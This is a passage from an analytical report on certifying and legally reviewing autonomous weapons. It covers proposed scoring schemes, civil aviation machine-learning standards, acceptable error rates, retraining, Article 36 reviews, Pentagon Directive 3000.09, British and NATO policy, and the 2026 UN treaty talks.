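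Testing many variants is better than testing the governor with one convoy. It also lets assessors include recognition, because they can record what the weapon senses as well as what it decides. The scores will still depend on how closely the simulated sensors resemble real ones.

### What a score can hide

Suppose a weapon makes 10 wrongful attacks in 1,000 simulated missions. If the lawyer decides that minimal compliance allows at most 20, the weapon is 50 percent better than the baseline. If the limit is 10, the same weapon only just reaches level 1. If the lawyer allows none, it fails, and no weapon could improve on the baseline by making fewer wrongful attacks. The resulting figure depends heavily on the lawyer's judgement, although it can look like a measurement of the weapon alone.

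Choosing the variants and the weights also requires judgement. If the weapon made no mistakes on them, adding 1,000 easy missions on an empty road would halve its rate of wrongful attacks. Arkin and colleagues don't give the formula that combines difficulty, capability and behaviour, so readers can't tell whether impressive design documents could offset poor conduct in the simulator.

Counting only the total number of wrongful attacks can also hide differences between weapons. One weapon's 10 may be scattered across many situations, while another's 10 may all be on surrendering soldiers. Commanders could keep the second weapon away from places where people are likely to surrender, but only if they knew about the pattern.

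Scores have some value because they let commanders compare two weapons on the same missions. They can hide judgements, but so can written certificates. The remedy is to publish the score with the lawyer's baseline, the set of missions, the weights and a list of the failures. Each level should also be stated for a named mission, since a weapon rated 3 in an empty desert may deserve a 0 in a town.

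### Who would decide, and what researchers have tried

| Proposal | What the assessment covers | Who judges | Main evidence | How long it lasts | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapusta and colleagues | The whole system within a stated scope | Reviewers that each programme chooses | Assurance cases | As long as monitoring and reassessment support it | The process still needs detail for practical use |
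| Fisher and colleagues | Each layer of decisions | An independent body | Formal verification and tests | Hard to fix, since learning and new surroundings create new hazards | Illustrations from seven fields |
| Conn and colleagues | Each autonomous capability | People responsible at each stage | Database entries, including test results | Developers update the entries throughout the weapon's life | A worked example on paper |
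| Arkin and colleagues | The weapon on a stated mission | A military lawyer sets the baseline and testers apply it | A graph of claims and simulated missions | No stated period | A use case and an unfinished graph, without scores |

None of the four papers reports certifying a weapon, so there is no evidence yet on whether any of these schemes would prevent wrongful attacks. The proposals use different terms but could be combined. An assurance case could take its list of hazards from the databases, use different evidence for each layer and include simulated missions among its tests.

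An independent certifier would be the hardest part of civil aviation certification to transfer to weapons. A civil aviation authority does not usually build the aircraft it certifies, but the same ministry may pay for a weapon system, test it, approve it and use it, and secrecy keeps most outsiders from seeing the evidence. An assessor inside the ministry could still have some independence if the programme's managers had no control over the assessor's budget or promotion.

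### How far civil aviation has got

Civil aviation has long certified software, and its regulators have worked on machine learning for several years. Development assurance levels determine how rigorous the work must be. According to The Air Current, they run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety.

The usual certification methods depend on tracing code back to written requirements and checking that tests exercise all of the code. Neither works well for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100 percent coverage while revealing almost nothing about whether the network behaves correctly.

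The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026 and said the committee was working through about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first version of the standard will cover only models that developers train beforehand on labelled examples and that do not change in service. It will go no higher than level C and will leave information security and human factors to other documents. Level B includes failures that could kill a small number of people, so the standard would normally exclude a civil function whose mistakes could be fatal and, by the same measure, a classifier that enables an attack.

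The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prefers to write general rules first. It published its first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and a second will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Comments on the first closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to rule-based AI and to operations with no human user present, with comments due by 12 August.

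EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in September that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. If the same principle were applied to weapons, software that suggests targets to an analyst would need very different evidence from software that releases an attack, even if both used the same classifier.

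The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proceeded case by case. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worked with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The two agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including the training data, the conditions of use and the test results. This trial was more concrete than any that the four frameworks above have had, but Collins chose an easy case, since the function is at level D and a pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

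The FAA has also criticised the draft standard for concentrating on how developers build a model rather than on evidence about the finished model. It expects requirements covering properties including the model's expected error, the confidence in that figure and the effect of small changes to the input. This criticism is persuasive for weapons, because commanders need to know how often the deployed classifier is wrong, and a careful development process only makes a good classifier more likely.

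The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems. Aviation regulators are starting with functions that can do little harm, in an industry where nobody is expected to deceive the sensors deliberately. Armed forces would be starting with the hardest case if they began with lethal decisions.

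### How many mistakes a certificate should allow

A certificate must set a testable limit on errors and state what that limit measures. Limits of 1 percent of objects examined, 1 percent of attacks, and one wrongful attack a year are very different. The limit based on the share of attacks is the most useful to a commander.

One approach is to compare the machine with people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin says he believes machines can behave better than soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and it doesn't feel fear or anger. It can have better sensors and combine information faster. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already expects. Arkin thinks this tendency probably contributed to the *Vincennes* shooting down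 an Iranian airliner. A robot serving beside soldiers might also report their crimes.

Arkin supports this with a 2006 U.S. Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Seventeen percent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Just under 10 percent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

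These figures are a serious indictment of soldiers' conduct, but they measure cruelty and indiscipline, not how often soldiers mistake a farm truck for a tank. A machine could be free of hatred and still be worse at recognising targets. If someone wrote a vengeful order into its rules, it would also carry out that order, which some soldiers would refuse. The point about self-protection is sound, but it favours unmanned weapons in general, because a person flying a drone from another continent is not in danger either. Arkin himself lists better recognition of combatants and civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

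It also matters which human the weapon is compared with. As with recognising surrender, soldiers' average conduct may be too low a standard. The best available alternative may also be a person using the same software, the combination that did best in Colonel O'Callaghan's satellite test. An autonomous weapon that outperforms an unaided soldier could still perform worse than a person with the software.

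Showing that a machine wrongly fires less often than soldiers do takes many tests. If soldiers wrongly fire in 2 percent of scenes and the machine does so in 1 percent, testers need about 1,800 independent scenes for the soldiers and as many for the machine to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. A lower error rate may not mean fewer victims. If the machine halves the share of attacks that are wrongful but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, the number of wrongful attacks rises by half.

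An absolute limit avoids comparing the system with human soldiers. Civil aviation sets such a limit for large airliners, under which each type of catastrophic failure should generally occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. For a weapon, an authority might allow at most one wrongful attack per 1,000 attacks. This limit would not loosen because soldiers in some war behaved badly, and developers would know it in advance.

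Any single limit will be wrong for some uses. One mistake in 1,000 attacks may be too lenient for a drone above a road with school buses, and too strict for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. A strict limit could also exclude a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the bomb a commander would otherwise use. By the 3/*n* formula, supporting a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent attacks without a mistake, which in practice means simulated attacks. Commanders may also come to treat the limit as an allowance, as they might with a cap on civilian deaths.

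Some people would reject these systems at any error rate. In the opinion article *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, Camosy (2026) argues that putting lives at the mercy of robots without human input violates the principles of our civilisation. This is close to Human Rights Watch's objection to "digital dehumanization". On this view, even a machine that never misidentified anyone would wrong the people it killed, because no person had decided that they should die.

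The usual reply to this principle is that if the machine made fewer mistakes than people do, more civilians would die under a ban, and they might not care whether a human or a machine had decided. "Human input" is also vague, since the commander who chose the road, the period and the rules provided some. But the reply depends on evidence that such weapons make fewer mistakes, and nobody has published any. The objection is also much weaker when the target is an incoming missile or an unstaffed radar.

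States could combine these positions. They could first decide which targets no certificate may cover, as the ICRC proposes for weapons that target people. For the remaining uses, an authority could set an absolute ceiling on the weapon's errors, so that a poor human record can't justify a poor machine. It could also require the weapon to do at least as well as the best human alternative, so that an army can't replace careful people with a worse weapon that stays under the ceiling. The authority would need to set a separate ceiling for each operating domain, with stricter limits for the gravest mistakes.

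### When developers retrain the classifier

A classifier's certificate depends on tests of one version, and retraining produces a new version that those tests did not cover. Kapusta and colleagues treat retraining as a modification that needs review, and require reassessment after any major change. In European aviation, even moving an unchanged model to a different computer calls for an analysis of what to check again. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that earlier certification "does not automatically carry over". The draft aviation standard excludes models that learn in service, so it avoids the hardest form of the problem.

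After retraining, the recognition and connection branches of the assurance case need new tests, but the rules branch remains valid if the rules and their conditions stay the same.

Developers need to test a retrained model for new faults as well as the one they meant to fix. Suppose they add training pictures of a farm truck that the old model often mistook for a tank. The overall false positive rate falls from 1 to 0.8 percent, but the rate for buses rises from 0.1 to 2 percent. The developers would miss this increase unless they tested buses separately.

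Requiring full certification for every update would also be risky. Opponents change their equipment and camouflage, and Conn and colleagues expect recognition systems to need frequent updates. If approval takes a year, soldiers may have to use a model known to be out of date. An authority could instead approve in advance a narrow range of changes and the tests each new version must pass. New pictures of vehicles already on the list might qualify, while a new type of target, sensor or network would need a full review.

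Frequent updates raise the chance that an error-prone model will pass certification. A model with an error rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests without a mistake. If developers submit 20 such models over a year, and each faces new tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. To keep this chance below 5 percent, the authority would have to require about 600 tests without a mistake from each version instead of 300.

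A certificate can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, for example when farmers buy new trucks, refugees arrive in buses or the army moves to another valley. It should therefore have an expiry date, and the authority should suspend it earlier if a runtime monitor or an incident report shows that conditions no longer match those in the tests.

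## Legal review and military approval

The certification schemes are still proposals. Today, lawyers normally have to review an autonomous weapon before an army uses it, and in some countries senior officials must also approve it. Neither procedure sets a maximum error rate for the classifier.

### What Article 36 asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty binds the protocol's parties, which number more than 170. Each party chooses its own review procedure and doesn't have to publish its reviews or show them to outsiders. Only a minority of the parties are publicly known to conduct regular reviews.

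The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. The U.S. Department of Defense still requires legal reviews of its weapons under its own policy. Türkiye said in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. It also declined to treat the experts' new text as settled customary law.

Reviewers traditionally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning its users cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use. For a rifle, they can answer from ballistic and medical data. The soldier and the commander must judge whether each target is lawful, and reviewers don't try to predict each shot.

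In an autonomous drone, software makes part of the choice of target. A lawyer who checks only that the missile hits what the drone selects will approve the weapon even if the drone might mistake a farm truck for a tank. The classifier's errors affect whether anyone can direct the weapon at a military objective at all. The targeting rules are now part of the weapon too, so the lawyer has to read them. If they contain no condition for a crew that is surrendering, the program will permit the same unlawful attack whenever the situation recurs.

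The review cannot settle everything, because proportionality and precautions depend on the particular attack. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that delegates discussed how to divide the work during the last week of the talks. The ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The British delegate wanted people to put their legal judgements into effect through controls on the system and on how and in what environment it is used.

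Both positions suggest that a useful review should end with conditions of use as well as a yes or no. Lawyers might approve the drone only for daylight, for two hours at a time, on roads that the army has closed to civilian traffic. A commander can check those conditions, but a condition such as "where civilian trucks are rare" is much less useful unless someone monitors the number of trucks.

Reviewers also have to decide which components count as part of the weapon. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that under the experts' phrase "operating together", states might have to review sensors and analysis software that are not weapons, merely because they may supply data to one. It is unclear whether states intended that. He contrasts a launcher, without which a missile can't fire, with assets such as a weather station, whose data help a missile battery but are not necessary for firing.

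A narrow review boundary would be a mistake for the split design, because lawyers who examined the drone but not the hospital database would miss the source of a blocking condition. Conn (2025) warns that an error in one component can have a "domino effect" on others, and counts external networks and users' inputs among the components. Reviewing every sensor in an army is hardly practical, so lawyers could instead start from the list of conditions that the rule-checker reads and trace each one to its source. They would then review the weather station only if a rule, or the estimate behind a condition, depended on the weather.

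### What evidence a lawyer would need

Additional Protocol I gives no error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate. A lawyer therefore has to form a judgement from technical evidence, and needs it in a form that answers legal questions:

| Question | Part of the system | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What will it attack by mistake, and how often? | Classifier | Error rates for ambulances, buses and other protected objects in each kind of scene, with the number of independent tests |
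| Could it follow its rules and still attack unlawfully? | Rule-checker | Every rule in plain language, and the program's answers to scenarios that lawyers wrote |
| What does it do when it cannot tell? | Connection | Trials with smoke, a missing map and a lost radio link |
| What did the tests leave out? | All three | A list of untested objects, places and weather |

A large share of attacks can be wrongful even when the classifier's false positive rate is low, so the lawyer needs to know the estimated share and what traffic the estimate assumes. The lawyer also needs to know that a proof about the rule-checker covers only its stored values, not whether they match the scene.

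Much of this evidence does not exist when Article 36 first applies. At the study stage developers may not have trained a classifier, so lawyers can examine only the intended targets, the draft rules and the plan for testing. They need to review the system again before purchase and once more before use. Procurement is when states conduct legal reviews, carry out assurance and specify how people and machines will interact, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing that the UN disarmament office lists among the experts' side events (UNODA, 2026). A ministry can use the contract at that point to require the evidence it will need. Obtaining the manufacturer's test images after delivery is likely to be harder.

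Lawyers could take some of the scenarios for testing a rule-checker from a compendium that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, used in workshops for delegates in 2026. The compendium contains realistic situations from international and civil wars, with legal questions about each.

### When an update needs another review

A legal review of one version of a classifier provides little assurance about a retrained version. Under the December 2025 *Rolling text*, a draft by the UN group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The group revised the draft before adopting its report in September 2026. According to a UN transcript, its chair by then preferred "material" to words such as "substantially",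 which he considered ambiguous. "Material" still doesn't specify how much worse a classifier may become before it needs another legal review.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures fundamentally affect the risk of unintended engagements. This requirement clearly covers a classifier that learns to recognize a new type of target. It may also cover an unchanged classifier moved from a desert to a town.

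The size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect. Lowering a classifier's decision threshold by editing one number can cause many more false positives, whereas a retrained model with millions of new parameter values might behave almost identically. Changes to the rules vary as much in their effects. Moving a boundary within an approved area is routine, but deleting a blocking condition changes what the weapon may lawfully do.

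Lawyers could avoid a full review of every version of a classifier by approving a range of changes in advance, as a certifying authority might. Independent testers would still have to measure each version to check the developers' claim that a change is minor.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 adds a military approval process to the legal review. It requires the department to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing a classifier on an ordinary set of held-back photographs would not meet this standard. The directive does not specify a number of tests or an error rate.

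The directive requires software verification but not mathematical proof, so ordinary tests of the rule-checker could satisfy it. After a change, testers must check that safety features still work, and they must test any new operating state, including one that results from machine learning. The directive's requirements for human-machine interfaces, cybersecurity and protection against tampering apply to the connection. The 2023 version also requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources, which Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identifies as new. An auditor could use that requirement to ask for the source of the claim "no hospital nearby".

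Scharre concludes that the directive's limits on time and place bar the department from fielding weapons "unbounded in time and geography". A rule-checker can enforce such limits with a clock and a navigation receiver. But the limits depend on what commanders and operators intend, so a weapon could operate over a very large area and still comply if a commander intended it.

Many autonomous weapons need two approvals from senior officials:

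1. **Before formal development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examine the design, the test plan and a preliminary legal review.
2. **Before fielding.** The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman, consider the finished system, its test results and a completed legal review.

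The under secretary for research takes part in the first decision but not the second, which is made once test results are available. A working group that includes the department's lawyers, AI office and operational testing director advises on both decisions.

The drone on the road would need both approvals because it selects which tanks to attack. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need them, and neither do systems that only jam equipment or supervised systems that defend a staffed base or ship against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles. These exemptions spare defensive systems that have to react quickly. They depend on the intended target, so a ship's gun meant for missiles remains exempt even though its software might mistake an airliner for a missile.

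The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that only suggests targets to analysts, such as Maven. Missile tests would also not normally examine inputs like the outdated record that may have contributed to the strike in Minab.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need". The legal review is still required, but senior officials no longer have to look at the test evidence before the weapon is fielded. Commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver in wartime, which is also when an opponent is most likely to change its vehicles and tactics.

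The January 2023 directive still appears to be in force in December 2026. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for an update because the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement over which weapons count as autonomous. Congress has concentrated on reporting. Successive defence acts require the department to notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and disclose any waiver. These laws leave the testing standards in a policy that the department can rewrite.

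### Fewer testers and a new command

The offices that examine the evidence have changed more than the directive has. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' testing under realistic conditions, cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. In August the department put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of its AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary.

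The directive's testing requirements stayed the same, but an independent office with half the staff can question fewer test plans. Senior officials who read only a summary can easily miss a flaw in a plan, such as counting video frames as independent tests.

Buying and command have also become more centralised. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The project's leaders issued a timetable on 30 November, under which they plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm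 up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress. The leaders plan to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December, and wrote that otherwise the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". None of the milestones Vincent reports changes who must approve an autonomous weapon. But the command's mission includes building unmanned systems rapidly and cheaply, and it may end up both buying and using them, which would give it an incentive to describe a borderline drone as semi-autonomous or to ask for a waiver. An independent tester who can delay fielding would help check that incentive.

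### British policy and NATO's principles

The UK is a party to Additional Protocol I, and military lawyers carry out the UK's weapons reviews. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), adds rules for all AI, from office software to weapons. It puts into practice five principles from the ministry's 2022 AI policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI and manage risks throughout each system's life, including those related to data, testing, safety and security.

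JSP 936 applies to a classifier even before anyone has decided to put it in a weapon. A fixed rule-checker might not count as AI on its own, but the policy covers it as part of an AI-enabled system. This breadth helps with software like Maven, which an American weapons review could miss, but it also prevents the policy from being very specific about attacks. JSP 936 sets no general limit on how many trucks a classifier may mislabel as tanks, so each project has to justify its own limit.

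The 2022 policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". British officials don't take this to mean that a person must approve each shot. At the 2026 talks, the UK delegate described human mechanisms as one part of a broader set of controls, and warned against focusing on a single moment in a weapon's life. On that view, a commander who decides which road the weapon covers, for how long and under what rules may have exercised the necessary judgement. That judgement is a safeguard only to the extent that the commander has good information about what the classifier will do there.

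NATO members agreed in 2021 that military AI should be lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and governable, with steps to reduce bias. Under the reliability principle, an application should have explicit, well-defined uses, and testing and assurance should cover those uses throughout its life. Testers could apply this principle directly to a classifier's operating domain. However, NATO leaves weapons review and approval to each member, so two members could accept very different error rates for the same drone.

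### Testing, reliability and targets in the treaty talks

The international talks might eventually produce a more uniform requirement. The December 2025 draft set out what the experts had provisionally agreed, with no part final until the whole text was. Under the draft, states should test weapons, including in "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", so that people understand what the weapons can do and what effects to expect. States should also train operators and commanders, reduce unintended bias in data sets, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The draft would prohibit using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

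These provisions cover the classifier only in general terms. A state could claim compliance after running ten simulations or ten million. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on the talks, recorded in January 2026 that some participants wanted the draft to restore earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. In September Armenia welcomed safeguards "concerning reliability and bias" in the revised text, which suggests that the revision restored some language on reliability.

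A rule-checker would be better suited to enforcing the proposed limits on use. The December draft proposed limiting the types of target that a weapon may attack on its own, and the duration, area and number of those attacks. It also called for people to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and for designs that prevent it from significantly changing its own mission settings, including by learning during use. A program can enforce most of the limits on use with a clock, a map and a counter, but it needs the classifier to identify the type of target.

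A limit on the number of attacks does not correct recognition errors either. In the earlier example, 24 percent of the attacks were wrongful even after the protected-area check. Limiting the drone to five attacks would reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks from about six to 1.2. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would still be 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75 percent. The limit is valuable because it stops a faulty weapon early. Some delegations asked the chair to restore it after he left it out of his suggestions for the final text.

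States found it harder to agree on targets. The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects" inside a defined perimeter. By the final week, the ICRC was asking states to reinstate the limit to objects that are military by nature. It also urged them to add a ban on targeting people (ICRC, 2026). Singapore objected to a separate proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said air defence may leave only seconds, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully.

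On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other issues. The matching provision in December had called on states not to make, buy or transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Without such a provision, a reviewer who wants to stop a weapon before production has less support in the text.

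The experts adopted their report the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria later told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

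In October, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol would normally bind the states that joined it, but on 21 November the Review Conference left the instrument's legal force undecided until the experts finish drafting it in 2028.

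The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Jurist attributes the weaker mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If the experts keep the December wording on testing, even a binding protocol would let each state decide how many mistakes its classifiers may make.
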